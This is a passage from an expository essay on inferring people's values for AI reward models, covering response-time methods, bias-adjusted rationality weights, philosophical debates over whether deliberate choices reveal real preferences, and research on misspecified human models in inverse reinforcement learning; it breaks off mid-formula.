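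Smokers can reach for a cigarette just as quickly, and the drift-diffusion model interprets both actions as strong preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a formula that makes this easy to see. If we record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

v/a = average choice / average time

Quick, consistent choices therefore imply a large difference in value. But the formula assumes that the running total starts halfway between the bounds, and a habit might make it start closer to one option's bound.

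Suppose a smoker doesn't care either way (v = 0), but the total starts at 0.3 in favour of smoking, with bounds of ±0.5. The smoker will choose to smoke 80% of the time, and decisions will take 0.16 on average. The average choice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the formula gives v = 0.5 × 0.6/0.16 ≈ 1.9. An observer who used only the choices would get about 1.4, so including the response times makes the error larger.

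To tell whether a habit reflects earlier deliberation or mere repetition, an observer would have to know how it began and whether the person's circumstances have changed since. A habit that began with a careful decision is good evidence about what the person wanted then, but weaker evidence about what they want now if, for example, they have since developed asthma.

### Training reward models with response times

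Despite these difficulties, several groups have begun to use response times to train reward models, the programs that learn to score options from people's choices. They do so mainly because choices alone reveal little about how strong a strong preference is. With bounds of ±0.5, a person picks the better option 98.2% of the time if the difference in value is 4 and 99.8% of the time if it is 6, so twenty choices would usually look the same in both cases. The mean response times, 0.12 and 0.08, are easier to tell apart.

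Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. A customer who skips one product at once and hesitates over another probably likes the second one more. They tested their formula on three sets of human choices and response times by fitting a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulating further answers from it. Within a fixed amount of the simulated person's time, a program that used both choices and times identified the favourite option more reliably than one that used only choices. The times helped most when preferences were strong, and when preferences were weak they added little but didn't make the results worse.

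The formula needs an average time for each pair of options, and most developers see each pair only once. They have to estimate the average from other pairs, and any error in it carries over to the estimated values. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem with a different measure of error for training. For bounds of ±1, the reward model minimises the average of

[Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t]²

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is an estimate of the average time for that pair, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the difference in value. The reward model learns r, a better estimate of the same difference. If t is slightly too high, the second term raises the expression in brackets and the third lowers it by nearly the same amount, so the error mostly cancels.

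They tested a version of this method on artificial data with 2,000 pairs of options. With bounds of ±0.5, the mean squared error in the learned values was 13.1 for choices alone and 9.3 with response times. With bounds of ±2.5, it was 20.2 and 10.1. The advantage grows with wider bounds because a very cautious person almost always picks the better option, so the choices carry little information about how much better it is. The researchers also reported lower errors with response times on a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images. They simulated the choices and times in both experiments with the drift-diffusion model, so neither experiment shows whether the method works if people don't follow that model.

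### Do real response times help?

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about how people decide. Some raters are slower than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same rater. It ranks the choices in each group from quickest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign bigger differences in value between the options in quicker choices. On artificial data, it matched an ordinary reward model using 61 to 83% as many choices. It did worse when the researchers shuffled the response times, which confirms that it was using them.

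Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. They suggest this is because the workers also had to rate several qualities of each answer and justify their choices, all of which took time. Reading time is probably also a problem. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need to take in a question may depend on the text, and a long answer takes longer to read even when the choice is obvious.

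Agreement between raters worked better. Four people had rated each pair of answers, and when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much the four agreed, the reward model improved by 3.0 percentage points on a separate test. Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight improved it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. But agreement does not protect against a shared bias. If all four raters prefer a confident answer to a correct one, this method will treat their preference as especially strong.

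Response times have been more useful in simple laboratory choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. A small language model was given a few choices by a group of people who were not in its training data, and it had to predict the group's other choices. With 16 examples, its accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, response times raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

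These results fit the drift-diffusion model's account of when response time should be informative. Choosing a snack takes little reading, and the same person makes many similar choices in a row. A rater comparing two long answers about tax law, by contrast, may pause to check a fact, look for a form or deal with an interruption.

### When many people's choices are mixed together

Response times might also help when a dataset combines many people's choices without recording who made them. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4, all with bounds of ±0.5. About 52% of the choices will be for A, so an ordinary reward model will rate A slightly higher. But B is better on average, because the average difference in value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Collecting more choices would not correct the model, but the response times provide some evidence of the error, since people who choose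 B take 0.16 on average and people who choose A take 0.23.

Echenique and colleagues prove that the average can be recovered from such data, even if each person makes only one choice. Their method converts each choice and how long it took into an estimate of that person's difference in value. Each estimate is very noisy, but the estimates are right on average. Researchers don't need to know the bounds in advance, because the method can estimate them from how common very short times are.

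The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay, which they had calculated by fitting each person's choices separately. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportion. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the score was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. Both scores are close to 1, which is evidence that the method works on real data, but the practical gain from using response times was small in this case.

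The proof assumes that everyone has the same bounds, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people. An impulsive person can then look like someone with strong feelings. If a person has bounds of ±0.5 and an observer assumes ±1, the formula that Li and colleagues use doubles that person's apparent preferences, so in a mixed group the people who thought least would have the most influence on the average. This is the opposite of giving deliberate decisions more weight.

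### Lowering β for choices that look biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use the content of a choice, instead of its timing, to judge how far to trust it. One example is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

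If a rater makes this mistake, an ordinary reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues therefore ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95, close to the usual value of 1, while a choice with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05, so it has almost no effect on the reward model. A choice never counts as evidence for the opposite answer, however high its D.

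They used two existing collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 questions covering 30 biases. The researchers left out one of these, stereotyping, because they consider it a social bias. They reduced each question to two answers, one correct or least biased and the other typical of the bias.

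The researchers simulated human raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B, which then answered questions it had not seen. The table shows how often it answered correctly on CogBias, including in two experiments with other proportions of biased labels. Before this training, it was correct 42.4% of the time.

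| Biased labels for each correct one | β = 1 for every label | β lowered for suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels for each correct one, the figures were about 10% with β = 1 and 49.2% with the adjustment. The adjusted model also scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained one, but with only 21 test questions the difference could be due to chance.

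Setting β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every label was no better than setting it to 1, and random values didn't help either. As with the dieter who buys cake seven times in ten, a uniform β cannot change which answer has more labels. With three biased labels for each correct one, the reward model scores the correct answer higher only if the β of the correct label is more than three times that of each biased label. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this condition.

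For the same reason, the judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered β for every label on a question likely to provoke a bias, accuracy on BRU fell back to 9.4%. That version discounts a rater who gets the Linda problem wrong and a rater who gets it right by the same amount. But the second rater's choice is especially informative, because it was correct despite the temptation to choose the biased answer.

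The method also improved a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Training on the CogBias labels did not noticeably reduce Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The training also showed some sign of generalising to new material. After training on BRU, the model correctly answered 44.3% of a sample of 100 CogBias questions about anchoring, up from 37.7%.

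### Where the right answers come from

The results behind the 67.6% average differed sharply between biases. For the 21 types that the judge could identify more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. The gain was at most one point for the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores, and found that the adjusted β values still did more good than harm when the judge was right only 57% of the time. They calculated this from the β values without training new models, so the finding doesn't show how accurate a model trained with such a poor judge would be.

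The researchers needed known right answers throughout, both to construct the pairs and to score the results. They also used accuracy on a separate set of questions to choose k and θ for CogBias. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores in those cases. Relying on right answers is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the answer follows from logic, but much harder for a choice between two styles of writing, or between cake and no cake.

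In the dieter's case, the judge's opinion would replace the right answer. Suppose the judge considers buying cake impulsive and gives each purchase a β of 0.05 and each refusal 0.95. The seven purchases then contribute about 0.35 in favour of cake and the three refusals 2.85 against it. A judge who thought dieters suffer from irrational guilt could swap the two β values and conclude, even more firmly, that the dieter wants cake. Both judges would be making a normative assumption, and we couldn't tell from the dieter's purchases which judge was right.

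Horter and colleagues recognise that their method risks paternalism, since it lets a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They say they apply it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for errors of logic and probability, but a weaker one for loss aversion, which they say may also distort people's feedback. Oprea and his critics have studied the same experimental data and still disagree about whether loss aversion is a mistake, so lowering β for loss aversion would mean assuming that Oprea is right.

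## Do deliberate decisions show a person's real values?

A deliberate decision might deserve extra weight because it is better evidence of what a person values. On this view, the person already has a utility function, and careful thought makes them more likely to choose the option it ranks highest. The previous section gave considered choices a higher β for this reason. But a deliberate decision might also have authority, meaning that what someone concludes after careful thought has a special claim to be their value, whatever they wanted before.

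Thinking about what one wants could reveal a preference that already existed, as weighing a suitcase reveals how heavy it already was. It could instead create the preference, as parents settle what their baby is called by choosing a name.

Suppose the person who gave up meat after reading about farming had enjoyed eating it for thirty years. If the decision is only evidence of what the person values, an observer has to weigh it against those thirty years and might conclude that it was a mistake. If reflection has authority over what counts as the person's values, the earlier meals show only what the person used to value.

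### What a resource-rational model can support

In Lieder and Griffiths's definition, the utility function is fixed before the thinking starts. The person choosing a snack looks at the chocolate to estimate how much they would enjoy it, and looking doesn't change that enjoyment. More thought can therefore make a choice better evidence of the utility function, at least when the thinking is worth the time and effort.

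The definition doesn't cover reflection that changes what someone wants. The dieter described earlier gets 5 units of pleasure from cake and 8 units of later regret, for a total of −3. Suppose the dieter spends an evening thinking about this regret, decides it comes from other people's opinions about weight, and stops caring so much. The regret falls to 2, and cake is now worth 3. An assistant could use a resource-rational model to work out the best way for the dieter to decide before or after that evening, but not to determine which of the two utility functions to serve.

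The model also does not establish that its utility function represents the person's values, so any authority that deliberate decisions have must come from outside the model.

### Savage changes his mind

One possible source is reflective endorsement, which means still standing by a desire after considering where it came from and what acting on it would lead to. A smoker who wishes to quit has both a craving and an opinion about it. If an assistant has to favour one, the opinion seems the better choice because it is the smoker's own judgement of the craving. The assistant can also say that it isn't imposing anyone else's idea of a good life.

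The statistician Leonard Savage gave a well-known example of reflection in 1954, which *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines closely. In a version of the Allais paradox, Savage first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Many people share these preferences, but they violate the axioms of expected utility theory, which Savage defended. To think it over, he imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide each gamble.

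| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes. He decided to ignore them, which reduced both choices to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

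Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage could learn from the axioms only that his two preferences conflicted, not which one to give up. He decided that by consulting his taste about a third choice, where he felt more confident. Someone with the same first reactions could reflect just as carefully and end up with Gambles 2 and 4, or decide that the axioms are wrong.

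If reflection settles what a person values, Savage's final preference is his real value because he endorsed it, even if he might have reached a different one. But this is little help to an assistant whose owner has not yet thought about the question, because there may be no answer to infer until the owner has.

### Setting aside choices made in error

Economists have looked for a way to discount some choices without judging what people ought to want. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; journal version 2009) defines "ancillary conditions" as features of a situation that may affect a choice but that an outside planner considers irrelevant, such as when the person chooses or which option comes first. Roughly, option A is unambiguously better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel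 accept that this method may not rank the options when the person's choices conflict.

Suppose the dieter would pay at most $1 for a slice of cake when ordering from the office, and at most $4 when standing at the counter. At 50 cents, the dieter buys it in both places, so by the rule, having the cake is better. At $5, the dieter refuses it in both places, so keeping the money is better. At $3, the dieter refuses it from the office but buys it at the counter, so the rule does not rank the two options. An observer who gave the office choice more weight would have an answer at every price.

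Bernheim and Rangel then propose setting aside choices as suspect if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example by overlooking one, forgetting a relevant fact or wrongly predicting the consequences. A mistake is a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that are not suspect. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. We wouldn't infer that the visitors want to be run over. Similarly, if the dieter misread the label at the counter, we could set aside the choice made there and conclude that a $3 slice is a bad buy.

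This is a good reason to discount some hasty choices, but not to favour deliberate decisions in general. A choice made in half a second counts in full if the person understood the options, while even a week of study leaves a choice suspect if the person studied the wrong information.

It also doesn't settle which choice to trust when the dieter understands the cake perfectly well in both places. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the choice made at a distance, because temptation can't interfere with it. Others would say that people can appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and think about it too abstractly from far away. We could ask the dieter which choice should count. But an answer given at the office is another choice made far from any cake, and asking whether that answer should count raises the same problem again. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that it would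 be arbitrary to let such choices about choices decide the matter.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Many economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen if they had made no errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. For instance, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, say that people often make decisions they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

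Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To show the problem, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has none of the four limitations on Sunstein and Thaler's list, and ask whether the display would still affect him.

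SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. But his knowledge and values may not settle how much pleasure a given gain in health is worth, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues argue that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning if he follows that feeling. His choices can therefore depend on the display, just as Joe's do. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal a hidden preference for cake or for fruit.

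They also argue that psychologists don't need such a hidden preference. If Joe gives more weight to whatever he is attending to, and the display affects what he attends to, this already explains his choices. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the wording of the task to make so much difference, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

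The best candidate for an inner rational agent is the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists call System 2, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. If System 2 had a complete and consistent set of preferences, deliberate decisions would be the obvious place to look for them. Infante and colleagues argue that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce its own answer to every question.

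### Can purification do without an inner agent?

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe prefers without imagining anyone inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then he prefers fruit, and choosing the cake was a mistake.

In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer with a fuller description of Joe. He cares about his health, but he also thinks small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought only enough money for the fruit. If we ask him which situation shows his true self, he may answer differently in each.

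This is a good objection to relying on a single expression of regret, but a person's regrets don't always cancel out. If Joe regrets the cake in front of the mirror, at work and even while eating it, and never regrets the fruit, most of the evidence favours the fruit. An observer can look for regret in many situations, but may find that the person's regrets are balanced, as Joe's are in Infante and colleagues' example.

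Another defence defines a person's improved preferences as the ones they would have if we made the smallest changes needed to remove contradictions from their attitudes. For example, if Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing the fruit, an intention to choose the cake conflicts with those attitudes, and replacing it is a small change. This definition needs no inner agent. However, several changes may be equally small. Savage, for example, could have removed his contradiction by changing either of his two preferences.

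Bernheim (2016) accepts much of the criticism. He suspects that "true preferences" are a fiction and that people often weigh different aspects of their lives against each other only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. But he still thinks we can identify mistakes. He imagines Norma, who picks a yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, when it really holds pears. If she likes apples better than pears, she should have picked the red box, which holds apples. Bernheim thinks behavioural economics gives us reason to overrule people's judgements about which option will get them what they want, such as Norma's choice of box, but not their judgements about what they want, such as her liking for apples.

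Infante and colleagues allow something similar when they discuss households that choose a more expensive tariff for the same electricity. So the inner-agent objection only slightly weakens Bernheim and Rangel's proposal, provided "mistake" means a misunderstanding of the options. It weakens much more the idea that careful thought uncovers an existing, complete ranking. On Bernheim's view, if Joe understands both foods, his quick choice of cake deserves as much respect as his considered choice of fruit.

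### Huckleberry Finn

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He thinks it over, decides that he ought to turn Jim in, and sets off to do it. When he meets two men looking for runaways, he instead lets them believe that the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox. They keep away, and Huck feels he has done wrong.

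A program that gave Huck's reasoning more weight than his unplanned lie would infer that he values the owner's property above Jim's freedom, and might then help him turn Jim in next time.

Jonathan Bennett introduced the case to philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He also thought that judgement should sometimes override sympathy. For example, a mother should hand her sick child to the doctor even if he screams and clings to her.

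Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she argues that he deserves praise because his action responds to moral reasons he could not have stated. She also thinks it can be rational to act against one's best judgement, which seems right when that judgement rests on ignorance or prejudice. In her view, people can care deeply about something without consciously endorsing that concern. Huck has come to see Jim as a person, and this affects his actions before it affects his beliefs about slavery.

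Some philosophers reply that Huck deserves no praise for doing what he thought was wrong, though he may not be to blame for failing to see that it was right. What we can infer about Huck's values from the lie depends on whether it came from something he cares about or just from a momentary reluctance. Arpaly recognizes that a good deed can have the wrong source, and she begins *Moral Worth* (2002) with Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor without earning our admiration.

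Huck's behaviour in other situations could help show whether he is squeamish or cares about Jim. If he is only squeamish, he would probably be relieved if someone else turned Jim in while he was away. If he cares about Jim, he would try to prevent it, and he would go on protecting Jim when it was inconvenient. That pattern would be good evidence that he values Jim's freedom, whatever he says when he reasons about it.

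Our own opinion of slavery can also easily mislead us about Huck's values. A manager might conclude, after much thought, that all applicants deserve equal treatment, yet quickly reject those with foreign names. As in Huck's case, reasoning and unreflective behaviour conflict. Most of us would say that the manager's reasoning shows the better values, but that Huck's behaviour does. A rule based only on how long each of them thought could not give both verdicts. We reach them by judging which values are better, and that is a different question from which values the person has.

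### Jams, courses and posters

Huck reasoned badly because he started from a terrible moral theory. Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that reasoning about preferences can cause problems even when little is at stake. In one experiment, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. The ratings of students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who had not.

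A second study involved 243 students choosing college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every feature makes the options seem more alike. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching version of the jam study, likewise explains that its participants probably focused on features that were easy to notice but irrelevant.

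Experts may not be the right standard for someone's taste in jam, since a student who prefers the experts' least favourite brand isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better test for our purposes: whether people were happy with what they had chosen. Participants picked a poster to take home. Those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from the other participants, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

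Wilson and colleagues considered whether people's attitudes are better informed after such analysis. The later dissatisfaction is evidence against this, because it came from the participants themselves. Still, someone could feel differently about a poster after three years than after three weeks. These are also small decisions, and the jam result comes from only 49 students, so it would need larger replications before it justified changing how a program weights people's choices.

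The experiments tested deliberation in which people put their reasons into words. They give no reason to distrust other kinds of care, such as tasting each jam twice. But a developer who asks people to explain their choices is asking for the verbal kind. The MultiPref crowdworkers had to give reasons, which might have made their judgements more careful, or might have led them to favour qualities that are easy to describe, such as length, over ones that are harder to describe, such as tact.

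### Who loses if effort sets the weight?

Suppose a city surveys residents about a new park and uses a program that gives more weight to people who take longer to answer. A retired resident might spend an hour on the survey, while a parent with two jobs answers in three minutes on the bus. The parent may want a playground just as much but would have less influence. The developers could reduce this problem by giving every resident the same total weight and using response times only to compare answers by the same person.

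Weighting decisions by the effort people put into them would undercount values that people express without deliberating. A father who gets up when his baby cries hasn't weighed the options, though he may have spent three weeks comparing prams. A carpenter sands the underside of a drawer, which nobody will see, because that is how she makes drawers. The father's choice of pram would count as stronger evidence of his values than his getting up at night, and the carpenter's care for her work would hardly count. People deliberate most when they find a decision difficult, which may have little to do with how much they care about what is at stake.

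Someone also has to decide which quick choices are mistakes and which show affection or skill. Liscow and Markovits warn in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics* that the economic experts who advise governments on people's mistakes differ greatly from the general population in their backgrounds and political views. A similarly unrepresentative group of developers could easily treat their own way of deciding as the careful one. They may, for instance, see a person who relies on an older sister's advice as less thoughtful than someone who makes a spreadsheet.

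### Using the person's own standards

We could instead ask people what they count as a good way to decide. Someone might want an assistant to ignore anything they order when hungry, to treat an angry email as a draft until morning, and to trust their first impression of a babysitter. A single rule based on response time couldn't represent these wishes, because this person wants more deliberation for the email and less for the babysitter. The father could say that he regards getting up at night as one of the best things he does. June Ku's proposal for interpreting brains also relies on a person's own standards, but it is far more elaborate.

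This seems fairer than using effort, but it gives the wrong answer for Huck. When he sets off to turn Jim in, his own standard is that conscience should overrule sympathy. By the end of the chapter, he has decided that doing right is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest. An assistant that followed the first standard would betray Jim, and the second would give it very little guidance. People learn their standards from those around them, as Huck did, and can have good values that, by those standards, they should ignore.

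Standards can also vary with the situation, as Joe's idea of his true self does. But an assistant could apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule to standards as well as choices, by asking the dieter about the standard in several places. If the dieter says "don't listen to me near cake" at the office, at home and at the counter with a plate in hand, the assistant has good grounds for ignoring what the dieter orders at the counter. If the dieter says it at the office but defends the cake at the counter, the dieter's two standards conflict, and asking which one to follow may only produce another answer that depends on where the dieter is.

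## What happens to the inferred values when the model of the person is wrong?

Even if an assistant knew which of the dieter's choices to trust, it could not infer what the dieter wants without a model of how the dieter decides. Every such model leaves something out. A mismatch between the assumed model and the way the person decides is called misspecification, and researchers disagree about how much it distorts the inferred values.

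### Limits that look like desires

In *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans describe three things an observer can get wrong about a person: what they can do, what they know and what they are planning.

If an observer wrongly thinks someone could have done something, the person seems to have chosen not to do it. Suppose the bakery takes only cash and the dieter never carries any. An observer who doesn't know this will infer that the dieter would rather go without cake.

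The inferred values can also be wrong when the model ignores gaps in what a person knows. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that this person wanted a walk. If another person keeps forgetting a password, the program might infer that they like resetting it.

Long-term plans make values harder to infer because most records cover only part of them. A website may record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not that the student later passes the exam and gets an internship. Brief records of many people also fail to show how each person changes. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6% may have switched to them and 4% away from them.

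Even deciding what counts as an action requires a judgement about the person's mind. In another of their examples, a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex. If a program labels the blow as an ordinary action, it will treat the blow as evidence of what the pilot values. The program can't tell from video whether the label is right, because video doesn't show what happened in the pilot's mind.

### When the wrong values predict better

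Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a program can predict 99 of the 100 days correctly by assuming that the person enjoys boring tasks. A program that models the goal correctly would predict all 100 days if the rest of its model were also right, but small errors elsewhere could bring it below 99.

Comparing the two explanations by Bayes's rule does not always identify the right goal. Suppose the wrong explanation gives boring work a probability of 99% every day. It then gives the whole 100-day record a probability of 0.99^99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037, which is low mainly because of the last day. If the explanation with the right goal gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 97%, it gives the record a probability of 0.97^100 ≈ 0.048, and the comparison favours the right goal by 13 to 1. But if that explanation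 is less precise about daily life and gives each day's behaviour a probability of only 90%, the record's probability is about 0.00003, and the comparison favours the wrong explanation by about 140 to 1. Another hundred days of the same kind would raise those odds to about 19,000 to 1.

One could object that real behaviour contains more clues. Someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for fun, so a program that included the person's goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but give a precedent for doubting it. Linguists expected programs that represented the grammatical structure of sentences to predict text better than programs that treated it as a string of words, but the simpler programs predicted better. Grammar mattered mostly in uncommon sentences, and the same may be true of goals, which could matter mostly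 on uncommon days. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to a person's goals and concentrating on those.

In the boring task, the wrong explanation is easy to expose because it predicts that the person will ignore a short-cut to the goal if one appears on day 50. Other errors are harder to expose. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict that he smokes with or without the treatment, so offering it would not show that the theory is wrong.

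### Which errors are harmless?

Some errors in the assumed planner do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones, for an observer with unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred utility function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order.

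By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model can be quite wrong about how the person decides and still identify the best policies, provided that the person takes the best action most often in every situation and takes every other action at least occasionally. By the stricter standard, it can be wrong only about β, an error that rescales all the utilities without changing their order. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choice is not robust to any error under either standard.

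For example, suppose a dieter is choosing lunch at a café, and soup is worth 3 to them, salad 2 and cake 0, counting later regret in full. Because cake is tempting, the dieter orders it on 40% of days, soup on 50% and salad on 10%. The last column shows the values an observer would infer from these choices using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| Lunch | True value | How often the dieter orders it | Inferred value (salad = 0) |
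|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 3 | 50% | log(50/10) ≈ 1.6 |
| cake | 0 | 40% | log(40/10) ≈ 1.4 |
| salad | 2 | 10% | 0 |

The observer is right that soup is best, so an assistant that orders soup does no harm. When the soup runs out, the assistant orders cake, the worst option. If the temptation were a little stronger and the dieter ordered cake on 50% of days and soup on 40%, the observer would also wrongly infer that cake is best.

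Skalse and Abate also considered wrong assumptions about the discount rate (how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one) and about the likely results of each action. None of the standard models is robust to either error, even by the weaker standard. But both standards require an exact match, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct values. They left that question for later work.

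### How far can a small error go?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two utility functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If the model is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate or the effects of actions, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true utility functions will be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

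Suppose a person who multiplies next year's rewards by 0.90 shows no preference between taking and declining a particular loan. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 looks for utilities that would make someone with that factor indifferent, and finds many.

| Inferred utility of receiving the loan | Inferred utility of repaying it a year later | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
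| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 91 | −100 | 0 | 1 |
| 910 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

All three rows fit the behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumption. In the last row, though, the loan would be a good deal at the person's actual factor of 0.90. With large enough numbers, the error would outweigh everything else the person cares about.

A sensible observer would choose the first row, or find out how large the loan was. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible utility functions could remove the problem, as long as the true one is still included. So their theorem shows that observers can't rely on a nearly correct discount rate alone, but it doesn't show that errors this large are typical.

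They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can have very large effects on the inferred preferences. The result covers every model in which a slight change in utilities changes behaviour only slightly, including the Boltzmann-rational model. One cause is that people can be nearly indifferent between options. Under the Boltzmann formula, a dieter who buys cake on 51% of evenings prefers cake, and one who buys it on 49% prefers to go without. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their preferences are opposite, so the distance between them is 1. The measure ignores how much is at stake, even though misjudging someone who hardly cares about cake does little harm.

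Skalse and Abate also cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman et al., 2021), which studies observers who are wrong about which actions are available to the person, as in the cash-only bakery example. The paper reports that such errors can be catastrophic.

### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but it too begins with a warning. When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, one can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose values are very different from those the observer infers. This hypothetical person is unusually drawn to exactly the actions that the observer happened to record.

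Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely and prove a better result under an extra assumption. Roughly, raising the value of an option must never make the person less likely to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The average squared error in the inferred values is then at most

(2/c) × D

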